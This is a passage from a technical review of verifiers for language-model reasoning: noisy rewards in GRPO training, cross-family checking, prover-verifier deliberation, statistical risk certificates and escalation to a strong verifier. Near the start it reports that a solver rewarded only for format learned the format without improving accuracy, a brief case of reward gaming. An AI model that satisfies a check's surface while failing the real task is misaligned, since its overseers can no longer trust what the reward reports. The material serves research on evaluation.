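Hou's rule depends on the verdict for a single solution. Averaging verdicts over all solutions with the same answer, as Mirror-Critique's rule does, would cancel much of this random noise. It would help less with a real verifier that makes the same mistake on every solution with the same wrong answer.

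Hou also used the degraded verifiers as the reward in 80 steps of GRPO training, where they did far less damage than in selection. With exact rewards, the solver's single-attempt accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of the rewards flipped, it reached 42.1% and 45.9% in two runs, keeping 91% and 106% of that gain. Selection with the same verifier kept only 57% of the possible gain. With 30% flipped, training kept 61% and 83% in two runs on a separate set of questions, and selection kept 14%.

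Training tolerates random errors because it averages over thousands of verdicts. Flipping a share ε of them reduces the average difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions from 1 to 1 − 2ε, but correct solutions still earn more. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not always cancel this reduction, although Hou argues that it does so exactly. If half of a group's solutions are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5 with or without flips, so the average advantage still shrinks by a fifth at ε = 0.1. The optimiser is more likely to compensate, because it rescales updates of any size to similar steps.

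Systematic errors don't average out. When the reward checked only the format, the solver learned to produce the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5%. Trained verifiers probably make both random and systematic errors, so these results don't guarantee that a 90% accurate verifier is good enough for training. The results also come from one small model, and Hou ran the training with exact rewards only once. Still, they suggest that a verifier needs to be more accurate to choose among answers than to train the solver that writes them.

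### A verifier from another family

A model family is a group of related models from one developer, such as Qwen3. Models in the same family are likely to miss the same errors, which is a reason to choose a verifier from a different family than the solver.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as solvers and verifiers on nine kinds of task. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however strong the solver is.

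Lu and colleagues intended the gain to predict how much accuracy improves when a system samples until the verifier accepts a solution, but it can overstate this improvement. In the 100-question example with one sample per question, 27 of the 30.5 accepted solutions (89%) are correct, while the solver is right 30% of the time. The gain is therefore 59 points, but sampling 64 times raises accuracy by only 27 points because the system then also answers the 40 questions it cannot solve. The gain is still useful for comparing solver-verifier pairs. In tests of 144 pairs, it correlated with the real improvement, more strongly as the limit rose from three attempts to ten.

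Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models in other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from models in other families.

The strongest families, Qwen3 and a set of small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. One reason may be that they already check their work while solving, so a second check adds little. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the distilled models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

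Reasoning training had a similar effect. The Qwen models solved more problems afterward and became better at checking solutions from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong solutions.

These comparisons do not fully separate the effect of model family from that of solver strength. When a Qwen3 model checks solvers from other families, most of them are weaker than the Qwen3 solvers. Weaker solvers leave more room for improvement, and their mistakes are probably easier to spot, as Iyengar's results for program tests suggest. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled the verifier's own. This is consistent with shared blind spots, but similarity may also reflect strength. A cleaner test would compare solvers from different families that have the same accuracy and make mistakes that are equally easy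 to spot.

Gains also varied by task and were larger in mathematics, logic and Sudoku than in factual questions. A filled-in Sudoku grid is easy to check without solving the puzzle, but checking a fact requires knowing it.

Alwani and Wang go further in *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* by hiding the solution from the verifier. A large model from a different family reads only the problem and writes a short program that tests a proposed answer. For the problem about Jeff and Brad, the program could test whether Jeff's share plus a quarter of it equals 100 dollars. An answer of 80 would pass and 100 would fail, however persuasive the solution was, because the verifier never sees it.

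In their baseline, the same model writes both the solution and the checks. Its false-acceptance rate on MATH-500 was 13.8% overall, rising from 1.4% at the easiest of the five levels to 30.8% at the hardest. If this rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, it would rise with difficulty even if the checks were equally good at every level, because the model gets more of the harder problems wrong.

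With the separate checker, Alwani and Wang returned an answer only when several independently written programs agreed. They answered 171 of 498 problems (34.3%) this way, all correctly. At 95% confidence, the true selective risk is at most 2.1%. The comparison with the baseline changes both the checker's family and whether the checks come from the model that wrote the solution, so it can't show how much the family contributes.

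MATH-500 is also an unusually favourable test, because the solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can reproduce 54.6% of it word for word. Mirror-Critique's solvers belong to the same series, so their results on this benchmark may have benefited too. On competitions held after the solver's training data ended, coverage fell to between 3% and 12%. The accepted answers were still correct, but 12% of the larger test set is only 15 of 125 problems, and 15 correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a selective risk of up to 18%. The checker appropriately refused most problems it could not confirm, but this left nearly all of the problems unanswered.

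### Making the solver defend its answer

The verifiers described so far read a finished solution and give a verdict. In *prover-verifier deliberation*, the verifier can also question the solver. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested this method on commercial models without further training. The method is modelled on interactive proofs from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover has to convince a sceptical verifier by answering its questions. The mathematical guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over, because a language model can defend a wrong answer well or reject a sound argument.

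The procedure for a multiple-choice question has three steps:

1. The solver chooses an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims and a short explanation.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the solver defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier judges again. If the verifier has not decided after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

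Sedoc and colleagues' system returns an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the solver has never changed it, because they treat a change as a sign of doubt. The verifier sees the solver's claims and explanations but not its private reasoning.

One question was how to design a quick test for a retrovirus. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver, chose to copy the virus's RNA into DNA for sequencing and then build a test that detects the virus directly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, objected that modern machines can sequence RNA without this step. Sonnet replied that copying is still the established method for clinical tests. Haiku accepted the reply, and the system returned the answer, which was correct.

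Sedoc and colleagues evaluated the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The next table shows the results with Sonnet 4.6 as the solver. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the scores are per 100 questions.

| Rule for answering | Model calls per question | Coverage | Accuracy of returned answers | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
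|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation with Haiku | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 128 | 24 | 52.5 | 28.3 |
| Deliberation, stricter Haiku | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 116 | 13 | 52.0 | 38.9 |
| Sonnet plays both roles in one call | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 104 | 20 | 42.4 | 22.2 |
| Eight samples, answer if all agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 130 | 12 | 59.6 | 47.5 |
| Eight samples, always return the majority | 8 | 100% | 83.3% | 165 | 33 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
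| Three models debate, answer if they agree | 9 | 95% | 85.7% | 162 | 27 | 68.2 | 40.9 |

The stricter Haiku has instructions to challenge by default. In the debate, three copies of Sonnet read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds.

Requiring eight samples to agree worked better than both forms of deliberation. It returned more correct answers than deliberation with the ordinary Haiku and half as many wrong ones. Mirror-Critique's comparison did not include this kind of refusal rule, which is a strong baseline for any trained verifier.

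Deliberation's advantage is that it costs less, because it needs about three calls instead of eight and some of them go to a cheaper model. But Sedoc and colleagues did not test agreement among three samples, which would also need three calls, so it is unclear whether deliberation is the best use of a small budget.

At λ = 1, always returning the majority answer also scores higher than deliberation. The answers that deliberation withheld were right 52% of the time, so withholding them raises the score only if the penalty is above about 1.1. At λ = 3, requiring all eight samples to agree scores highest in the table.

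Questioning the solver still catches errors that agreement among samples misses. The eight samples agreed on a wrong answer for 12 questions, and the stricter deliberation withheld an answer on 8 of them. Answering only when an answer passes both checks gives 103 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, or 96.3% accuracy at 54% coverage. Compared with requiring agreement alone, this loses 27 correct answers to avoid 8 errors, so it is worthwhile when the penalty per wrong answer is above about 3.4. It also takes around 14 calls per question.

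### A strict verifier and a strong solver

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as its verifier, reached 97.6% accuracy at 43% coverage, giving 83 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. The system withheld the other 113 answers, of which 71 were correct and 42 were wrong. Withholding them improves the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1.7 times the reward for a correct one. In chemistry, the verifier was so strict that the system answered only 16% of the questions.

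With extended reasoning, eight samples from GPT-5.4 agreed on 90% of the questions and were right on 97.2% of those. This comparison does not isolate the value of deliberation, because the solver in the deliberation runs did not use extended reasoning. But a user who wants reliable answers from GPT-5.4 could get about the same selective risk at twice the coverage by using more reasoning and sampling.

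High accuracy among returned answers can also come from the solver alone. With the small Gemini Flash-Lite as its verifier, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 57% of the questions and got 97.3% of those right, but the answers it withheld were also right 90.7% of the time. Withholding them is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 10 or more.

The balance between coverage and risk varied widely between runs. In Sedoc and colleagues' main results, shown in the table, the standard protocol reached 84.2% accuracy at 77% coverage. In another run, listed in an appendix, it reached 93.5% accuracy at 54.5% coverage. The appendix also lists a "self-play" run, presumably with one model in both roles, that reached 94.4% accuracy at 63.1% coverage. At least in the appendix runs, there is no sign that a separate verifier was better.

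In the same appendix, when the system could try again after a rejection, coverage was 79.8% and accuracy was 88.6%. Compared with the 54.5% run, it returned about 39 more correct answers and 11 more wrong ones. The acceptance formulas predict this pattern.

### When the verifier is out of its depth

*Humanity's Last Exam* collects expert questions from many fields, written to be hard for the best models. On it, Sonnet 4.6 with Haiku 4.5 was right on 15.2% of the answers it returned, compared with 22.3% of those it withheld.

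The acceptance rates r and f, calculated from the published accuracy and coverage, show what changed. Here, an answer counts as accepted if the verifier approved it and the solver never changed it.

| Test | Solver and verifier | Solver's overall accuracy | Correct answers accepted (r) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 76.8% | 84% | 52% |
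| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.8% | 54% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 23% | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 69% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 68% | 39% |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted about half of Sonnet's wrong answers. Most of the returned answers were still right because Sonnet answered three quarters of the questions correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet was usually wrong, and Haiku accepted a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones, so an answer was less likely to be correct if Haiku accepted it.

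Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges claims it partly understands and accepts those it cannot judge at all. They did not test this explanation, and the reversal may be partly due to chance. Even if the run covered all 513 questions in their main experiment on this test, a difference of 7.1 points would be borderline statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that Haiku's acceptance gave no good reason to answer.

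A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, did separate right from wrong answers: 59.0% of the answers it returned were correct, compared with 31.0% of those it withheld. But its selective risk was 41%, so refusing every question would have scored better at any penalty above about 1.4. In mathematics, 76.7% of the returned answers were correct. In engineering, only 31.2% were, compared with 55.6% of the withheld answers, although there were only 25 engineering questions.

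Measuring the difference in accuracy between returned and withheld answers requires labelled questions, although Sedoc and colleagues describe a shrinking difference as a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. A verifier judging answers beyond its knowledge can still accept them at a normal rate. The 69% and 65% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would look like ordinary coverage figures to a user who didn't know which answers were right.

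## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold computed from a penalty is right only if the verifier's scores are calibrated, and few of the scores described so far have been shown to be. A developer with labelled problems can instead choose the threshold from observed errors, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for image classifiers. But with only a few labelled problems, the observed error rate can by chance be lower than the true one.

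A statistical guarantee accounts for this kind of luck. The user sets a maximum selective risk α and a failure probability δ. The procedure must then choose its threshold so that, over repeated draws of labelled problems, the true selective risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. Such guarantees are called distribution-free because they hold for any distribution of scores, even if the verifier is badly calibrated. They require the labelled problems and the later questions to come from the same source.

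*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tests these guarantees when labels are scarce, as they are when an expert has to grade each solution. The study used about 37,000 graded solutions from seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, whose accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 33% to 91%. It had only 67 to 158 problems per model for setting the threshold.

The verifiers were simple classifiers trained on five kinds of signal, three of which are used in the main results. "Confidence" summarises the probabilities the solver gave to the text it wrote. The "probe" reads the solver's internal activations directly, while the "J-lens" translates those activations into words and tracks how they change from step to step. None of the five signals comes from a trained critic like the one in Mirror-Critique.

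### The certificate, step by step

The standard procedure works as follows:

1. Take one solution to each calibration problem and sort the solutions by verification score.
2. Fix in advance up to 20 candidate sizes for the accepted set, such as the top 40 or the top 60 solutions.
3. For each size, count the wrong solutions among those above the corresponding threshold.
4. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate from that count, using the exact binomial method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.
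5. Choose the largest set whose limit is at most α. If there is none, issue no certificate and refuse every question.

Only one solution per problem counts as an independent observation, because solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. Sixteen solutions to each of 74 problems therefore give 74 independent observations.

The next table shows hypothetical results for 100 calibration problems with α = δ = 0.10.

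| Accepted set | Wrong solutions | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 0 | 0% | 12.4% | no |
| Top 60 | 0 | 0% | 8.5% | yes |
| Top 80 | 1 | 1.3% | 8.9% | yes |
| Top 90 | 4 | 4.4% | 13.3% | no |

The procedure sets the threshold just below the top 80. The top 40 fail even though they contain no errors, because 40 solutions are too few to rule out a true error rate above 10%.

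The limits in the table account for the number of candidate thresholds. Each limit fails with probability at most δ/20, or 0.5%, so the chance that any of the 20 fails is at most δ. Without this division, that chance could exceed δ. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes the same correction and also returns nothing when no threshold qualifies. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) tries every distinct score as a threshold without the correction, so it claims no finite-sample guarantee.

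### Why 51 correct solutions are the minimum

The easiest set to certify contains no errors. If the true error rate were exactly α, the chance of seeing m correct solutions in a row would be (1 − α)ᵐ. The certificate requires this chance to be at most δ/G, where G is the number of candidate sizes, so

m ≥ ln(G/δ) / −ln(1 − α).

With α = δ = 0.10 and G = 20, this is (ln 200)/0.105 = 50.3, so a certificate requires at least 51 accepted solutions if none are wrong, and at least 72 if one is wrong. If 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong, which is half the permitted rate, a certificate requires about 195 accepted solutions, more than any calibration set in the study contained. For α = 0.05, the minimum with no errors is 104, and every signal had coverage below 0.1% on every model.

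These are counts of accepted solutions, so the number of problems to label is larger. Qwen3-8B had 74 calibration problems and an error rate of about 9%, or roughly seven wrong solutions. To certify even that rate, the verifier would have to rank 58 correct solutions above all the wrong ones. The verifiers for this model ranked too poorly to do so except by luck.

Accepting every answer would meet any target at or above the solver's own error rate, so such a target doesn't test the verifier. Balaji therefore also set the target at three quarters of each solver's error rate and ran 1,000 trials for each pair of a model and a signal. Averaged over the 21 pairs, the procedure issued a certificate in 10% of trials and answered 5% of the questions. Coverage reached 10% for only two pairs. These targets are demanding relative to each solver's error rate, but they can still allow many errors. For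 the weakest solver, about half the accepted answers may be wrong.

A tighter formula for the upper limit would not help much. The exact binomial limit is the best available for a fixed accepted set (unless the test itself uses randomness), and two alternatives gave lower coverage. Conformal selection, which controls the expected share of errors among accepted solutions, has a different minimum requirement. It compares each new solution with the wrong solutions in the calibration set, so it needs many of them. With 25 wrong solutions and α = 0.10, it must accept either at least 38.5% of the new solutions or none. A more accurate solver makes this requirement harder to meet because it supplies fewer wrong solutions.

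### A valid certificate can usually be wrong

Refusing to issue a certificate counts as a success under the guarantee, because a system that answers nothing makes no errors. But users act only on certificates that are issued.

Suppose the procedure issues a certificate with probability P. The chance that it issues one that fails is at most δ, so the share of issued certificates that fail is at most

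δ/P.

With δ = 0.10 and P = 0.5, up to 20% of issued certificates can fail. If P is 0.10 or less, the formula sets no limit. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, accept every answer 10% of the time, and otherwise issue no certificate. If the solver's error rate is above α, every certificate issued is wrong, yet the procedure satisfies the guarantee.

The standard procedure can behave in much the same way. Real test sets are too small to show whether a given certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated scores from bell curves, for which the true risk can be calculated. He drew 20,000 calibration sets for each setting. Ranking is again the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one.

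| Solver's error rate | Ranking | Calibration problems | Target α | Certificates issued | Issued certificates that were wrong | Failures over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 55.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% | 0.3% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% | 0.3% |

The last column stays far below the permitted 10% in every row, but in the last two rows most of the certificates a user would see are wrong.

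The minimum size explains the last row. At α = 0.11, a certificate needs at least 46 correct solutions out of 78. With these simulated scores, the top 46 have a true error rate just under 11%, and larger sets exceed 11%. A set large enough to certify can therefore pass only if the sample happens to contain unusually few errors.

The same calculation shows why the wrong certificates missed only slightly. In that row, half of them had a true risk of at most 12.2%, against the certified limit of 11%, a difference a user would hardly notice. More seriously, a certificate from a procedure that rarely succeeds is little evidence that the system meets its target, and the usual reports of average coverage don't reveal this. Balaji recommends publishing P next to coverage.

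### An improved procedure

Dividing δ by 20 is the main reason the standard procedure issues so few certificates. In the simulations it failed in at most 0.3% of draws when 10% was allowed. Balaji's alternative, called FS-floor, avoids the division by testing thresholds in a fixed order:

1. Use the verifier's training problems to fix a list of thresholds from strict to lenient, before looking at any calibration label.
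2. Skip the thresholds that would accept too few solutions to earn a certificate. Without the division by 20, the minimum at α = δ = 0.10 is 22 correct solutions instead of 51. A simulation run beforehand sets the starting size at between one and four times the minimum, since starting at the minimum itself would mean that one error ends the search.
3. Test each threshold in turn at the full δ, stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

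The procedure can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first threshold on the list whose true risk exceeds α. That threshold was fixed before the calibration labels came in, so it passes with probability at most δ. Testing later thresholds does not increase the probability of a false certificate.

The next table gives averages over the 21 pairs.

| Target, as a share of the solver's error rate | Coverage, standard | Coverage, FS-floor | Certificates issued, standard | Certificates issued, FS-floor |
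|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.004 | 0.03 | 1% | 7% |

FS-floor had higher coverage for every pair at all three targets. It does not directly control how often issued certificates fail, but issuing them more often lowers the upper limit on that failure rate, δ/P. In the simulated setting where 52% of the standard certificates were wrong, FS-floor issued a certificate in 12% of draws, and a little under a fifth of those certificates were wrong.

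Coverage of 0.16 still leaves most questions unanswered, and no method of this kind can work with fewer than 22. The remaining ways to improve coverage are more labels and a better verifier. For a solver with a 16% error rate and a target of 12%, the simulations suggest that a verifier with a ranking of 0.76 would get a certificate in most draws from about 200 problems and cover half the solutions from about 500. With a ranking of 0.66, even 3,000 problems would not be enough to cover half. In the real data, too, coverage followed the verifier's ranking more closely than the solver's accuracy. The probe had about twice the coverage of the confidence signal at the loosest target and three times its coverage at the 75% target. When labels are few, training a verifier that ranks better may therefore help more than training a stronger solver.

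### Harder questions

A certificate does not cover questions from another source. Balaji kept each verifier and its GSM8K threshold fixed and applied them to the same model's answers on four other kinds of test, covering school science, common sense, yes/no questions and logic. The target was the solver's error rate on GSM8K. In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, test and signal, the solver's overall error rate on the test was above the target. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of those 45 combinations and in none of the other 27.

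The verifiers had become nearly useless. In the median case, the answers they accepted were wrong 94% as often as all answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 41% of the logic questions wrong, and 42% of the answers its confidence signal accepted were wrong, against a target of 22%. These verifiers were trained on a small number of GSM8K problems, so one with broader training might transfer better. But the threshold alone doesn't reveal this failure, because the system goes on accepting answers as before.

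### Choosing the best of n with the certified score

Systems like those of Cobbe and colleagues use the verification score to choose among several solutions. If the threshold was calibrated on single solutions, the calibration no longer matches how the threshold is used, even when the questions are the same.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) proves that if a score is calibrated for single responses, the highest-scoring of N responses can be less accurate than its score indicates, but not more. The proof assumes that easier questions tend to get higher scores and that, at any score, answers to easier questions are right at least as often as answers to harder ones.

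Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each solution to an easy question is equally likely to score 0.8 or 0.95, and each solution to a hard one is equally likely to score 0.8 or 0.3. Solutions that score 0.8 are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 65% of the time on hard ones. This averages to 80%, so the score of 0.8 is accurate on average. When the system picks the highest-scoring of eight solutions, the top score is almost always 0.8 on a hard question, but only 0.4% of the time on an easy one, because none of the eight can score 0.95. Almost all the selected answers that score 0.8 therefore come from hard questions, and only about 65% of them are right.

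Differences of this kind occur in practice. *StartLux-Decision* used the average score of the competing candidates to measure how easy each question was. Among responses that its verifier scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 75.6% were correct on the hardest group of questions and 98.3% on the easiest.

Balaji used two models and up to 32 solutions per problem to test the effect on certificates. The table shows the error rate among accepted answers as a multiple of the target.

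| Model and signal | Certificates issued | One solution | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

In the first row, where the target was 10%, choosing from 32 solutions raised the error rate from about 9% to 15%. Because most trials issued no certificate, the measured error rate still exceeded the target in fewer than 10% of all trials, and anyone auditing only this overall figure would have found nothing wrong.

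Running the same best-of-n selection on the calibration problems restores the guarantee, because the threshold is then calibrated on the kind of answers the system will return. But coverage fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four cases, and rose from 9% to 22% in the fourth, where selection had made the answers more accurate. For a system like Mirror-Critique, each calibration point would have to be the answer that won the weighted vote, together with its mean score.

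Selecting among verifiers causes a similar problem. If a developer tries ten verifiers on the same calibration problems, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as ten times δ. If the developer also revises the verifiers after seeing the results, that limit no longer holds. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one hidden test task is drawn at random from N tasks and reused for every candidate. Each of N candidate systems can pass only one task, and no two can pass the same one. Any given candidate has a 1/N chance of passing, but a developer who tries them all is certain to find one that passes.

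### Sending doubtful cases to a better verifier

When a verifier is unsure, a system can use a better check instead of declining to answer. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system with a cheap, unreliable "weak" verifier and an expensive "strong" one, such as a human expert. The system accepts each solution, rejects it or sends it to the strong verifier, whose verdict counts as the truth.

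They prove that if the weak scores are calibrated, the best policy needs just two thresholds. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0, as before, and a strong check subtracts c from the score. Checking a solution that has probability p of being correct scores p − c on average, because the system returns the solution only if it is right. This beats abstaining when p is above c, and it beats answering unchecked when p is below 1 − c/λ. With λ = 3 and c = 0.2, the system should abstain below 0.2, check between 0.2 and 0.93, and answer unchecked above 0.93. Without a strong verifier, it would abstain below 0.75.

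Their algorithm adjusts both thresholds as it runs, using the strong verifier's verdicts, and does not need calibrated scores. Let a be the target for the share of wrong solutions that the system accepts unchecked. Whenever a strong check finds a wrong solution, the algorithm raises the upper threshold in proportion to 1 − a if the solution scored above it, and lowers it in proportion to a otherwise. These changes balance when a share a of the wrong solutions score above the threshold. The lower threshold follows the same principle for correct solutions that the system rejects.

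The algorithm also has to send a random sample of the solutions it confidently accepts or rejects to the strong verifier. Otherwise it could accept nearly everything and its errors would go undetected. It weights the verdicts from these checks in proportion to how rare the checks are.

The resulting guarantee holds for any questions, even if they become harder over time or depend on earlier verdicts. This is a large advantage over a frozen certificate, but the guarantee is weaker in three ways.

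First, the guarantee limits the false-acceptance rate rather than selective risk. With a 5% target and a solver that is wrong 80% of the time, the system could accept 4 of the 80 wrong solutions in every 100. If it also accepted all 20 correct ones, 17% of its answers would be wrong. With a solver that is wrong 20% of the time, the same target would give a selective risk of about 1%.

Second, the guarantee is an average over the whole run, so it permits a burst of errors just after the questions change.

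Third, it includes an allowance that shrinks slowly. After W wrong solutions, the false-acceptance rate can exceed its target by

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηW) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(qW)) + ln(4/δ)/(3qW),

where η is the step size and q the smallest probability of a random check. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.10, the allowance is 32 percentage points after 1,000 wrong solutions and still about 3 points after 100,000. The measured rates were much better than this worst case. With 5% targets on MATH problems, between 4.7% and 5.3% of wrong solutions were accepted unchecked, although Kiyani and colleagues set the step sizes and starting thresholds separately for each level of difficulty.

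The savings were measured with GPT-4o-mini as the solver and DeepSeek-Chat as the weak verifier. The table shows results on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, where the system checks each move as the solver proposes it. The targets apply to both kinds of error.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier for every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
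| Two thresholds, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 10% targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

The 1% targets saved 46% of the strong checks and lost about one point of accuracy. On the hardest MATH problems, the system saved a smaller share of the checks and lost more accuracy, reaching 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. The weak verifier was less decisive on these problems, and its ranking score was only 0.74, compared with 0.88 on easy problems. A poor verifier therefore leads to more strong checks in this system, whereas in Balaji's experiments it led to missing certificates.

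In both experiments the strong verifier had the right answer. For Sudoku it was a program that held the finished grid, and for MATH it was GPT-4o comparing the solver's answer with the reference. The savings therefore apply where a reliable check exists but is expensive. On a research problem with no such check, the system would again have to abstain on cases in the middle band.

### Confident errors that an average hides

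Even if a certificate is correct and the questions stay the same, it only bounds the average risk over all accepted answers. Suppose a system returns 90 algebra answers with a 2% risk of error and 10 geometry answers with an 80% risk. The overall risk is 9.8%, so a certificate that the risk is at most 10% is correct, even though someone who asks only about geometry will get wrong answers 80% of the time.

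Lu objects to relying on language models as judges because a model can be confidently wrong on a group of cases that anyone could identify in advance, even if it is well calibrated on average. Abstaining on uncertain cases leaves these confident mistakes in place. Lu considers abstention useful only with a proven limit on errors in the remaining cases, or with a sound fallback.

The certificates guarantee only an average, so the objection does not refute them, but it limits what a user can conclude from one. Sedoc and colleagues' strongest pair on *Humanity's Last Exam* may be an example, since its verifier was informative overall but misleading in engineering.

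A developer who knows the groups in advance can certify each one separately, but this takes more labels. For ten topics with α = 0.10, and a total chance of 10% that any of the ten certificates fails, the standard procedure needs at least 73 accepted solutions in each topic, all of them correct, or 730 in all. Groups that nobody has thought to separate are still covered only on average.
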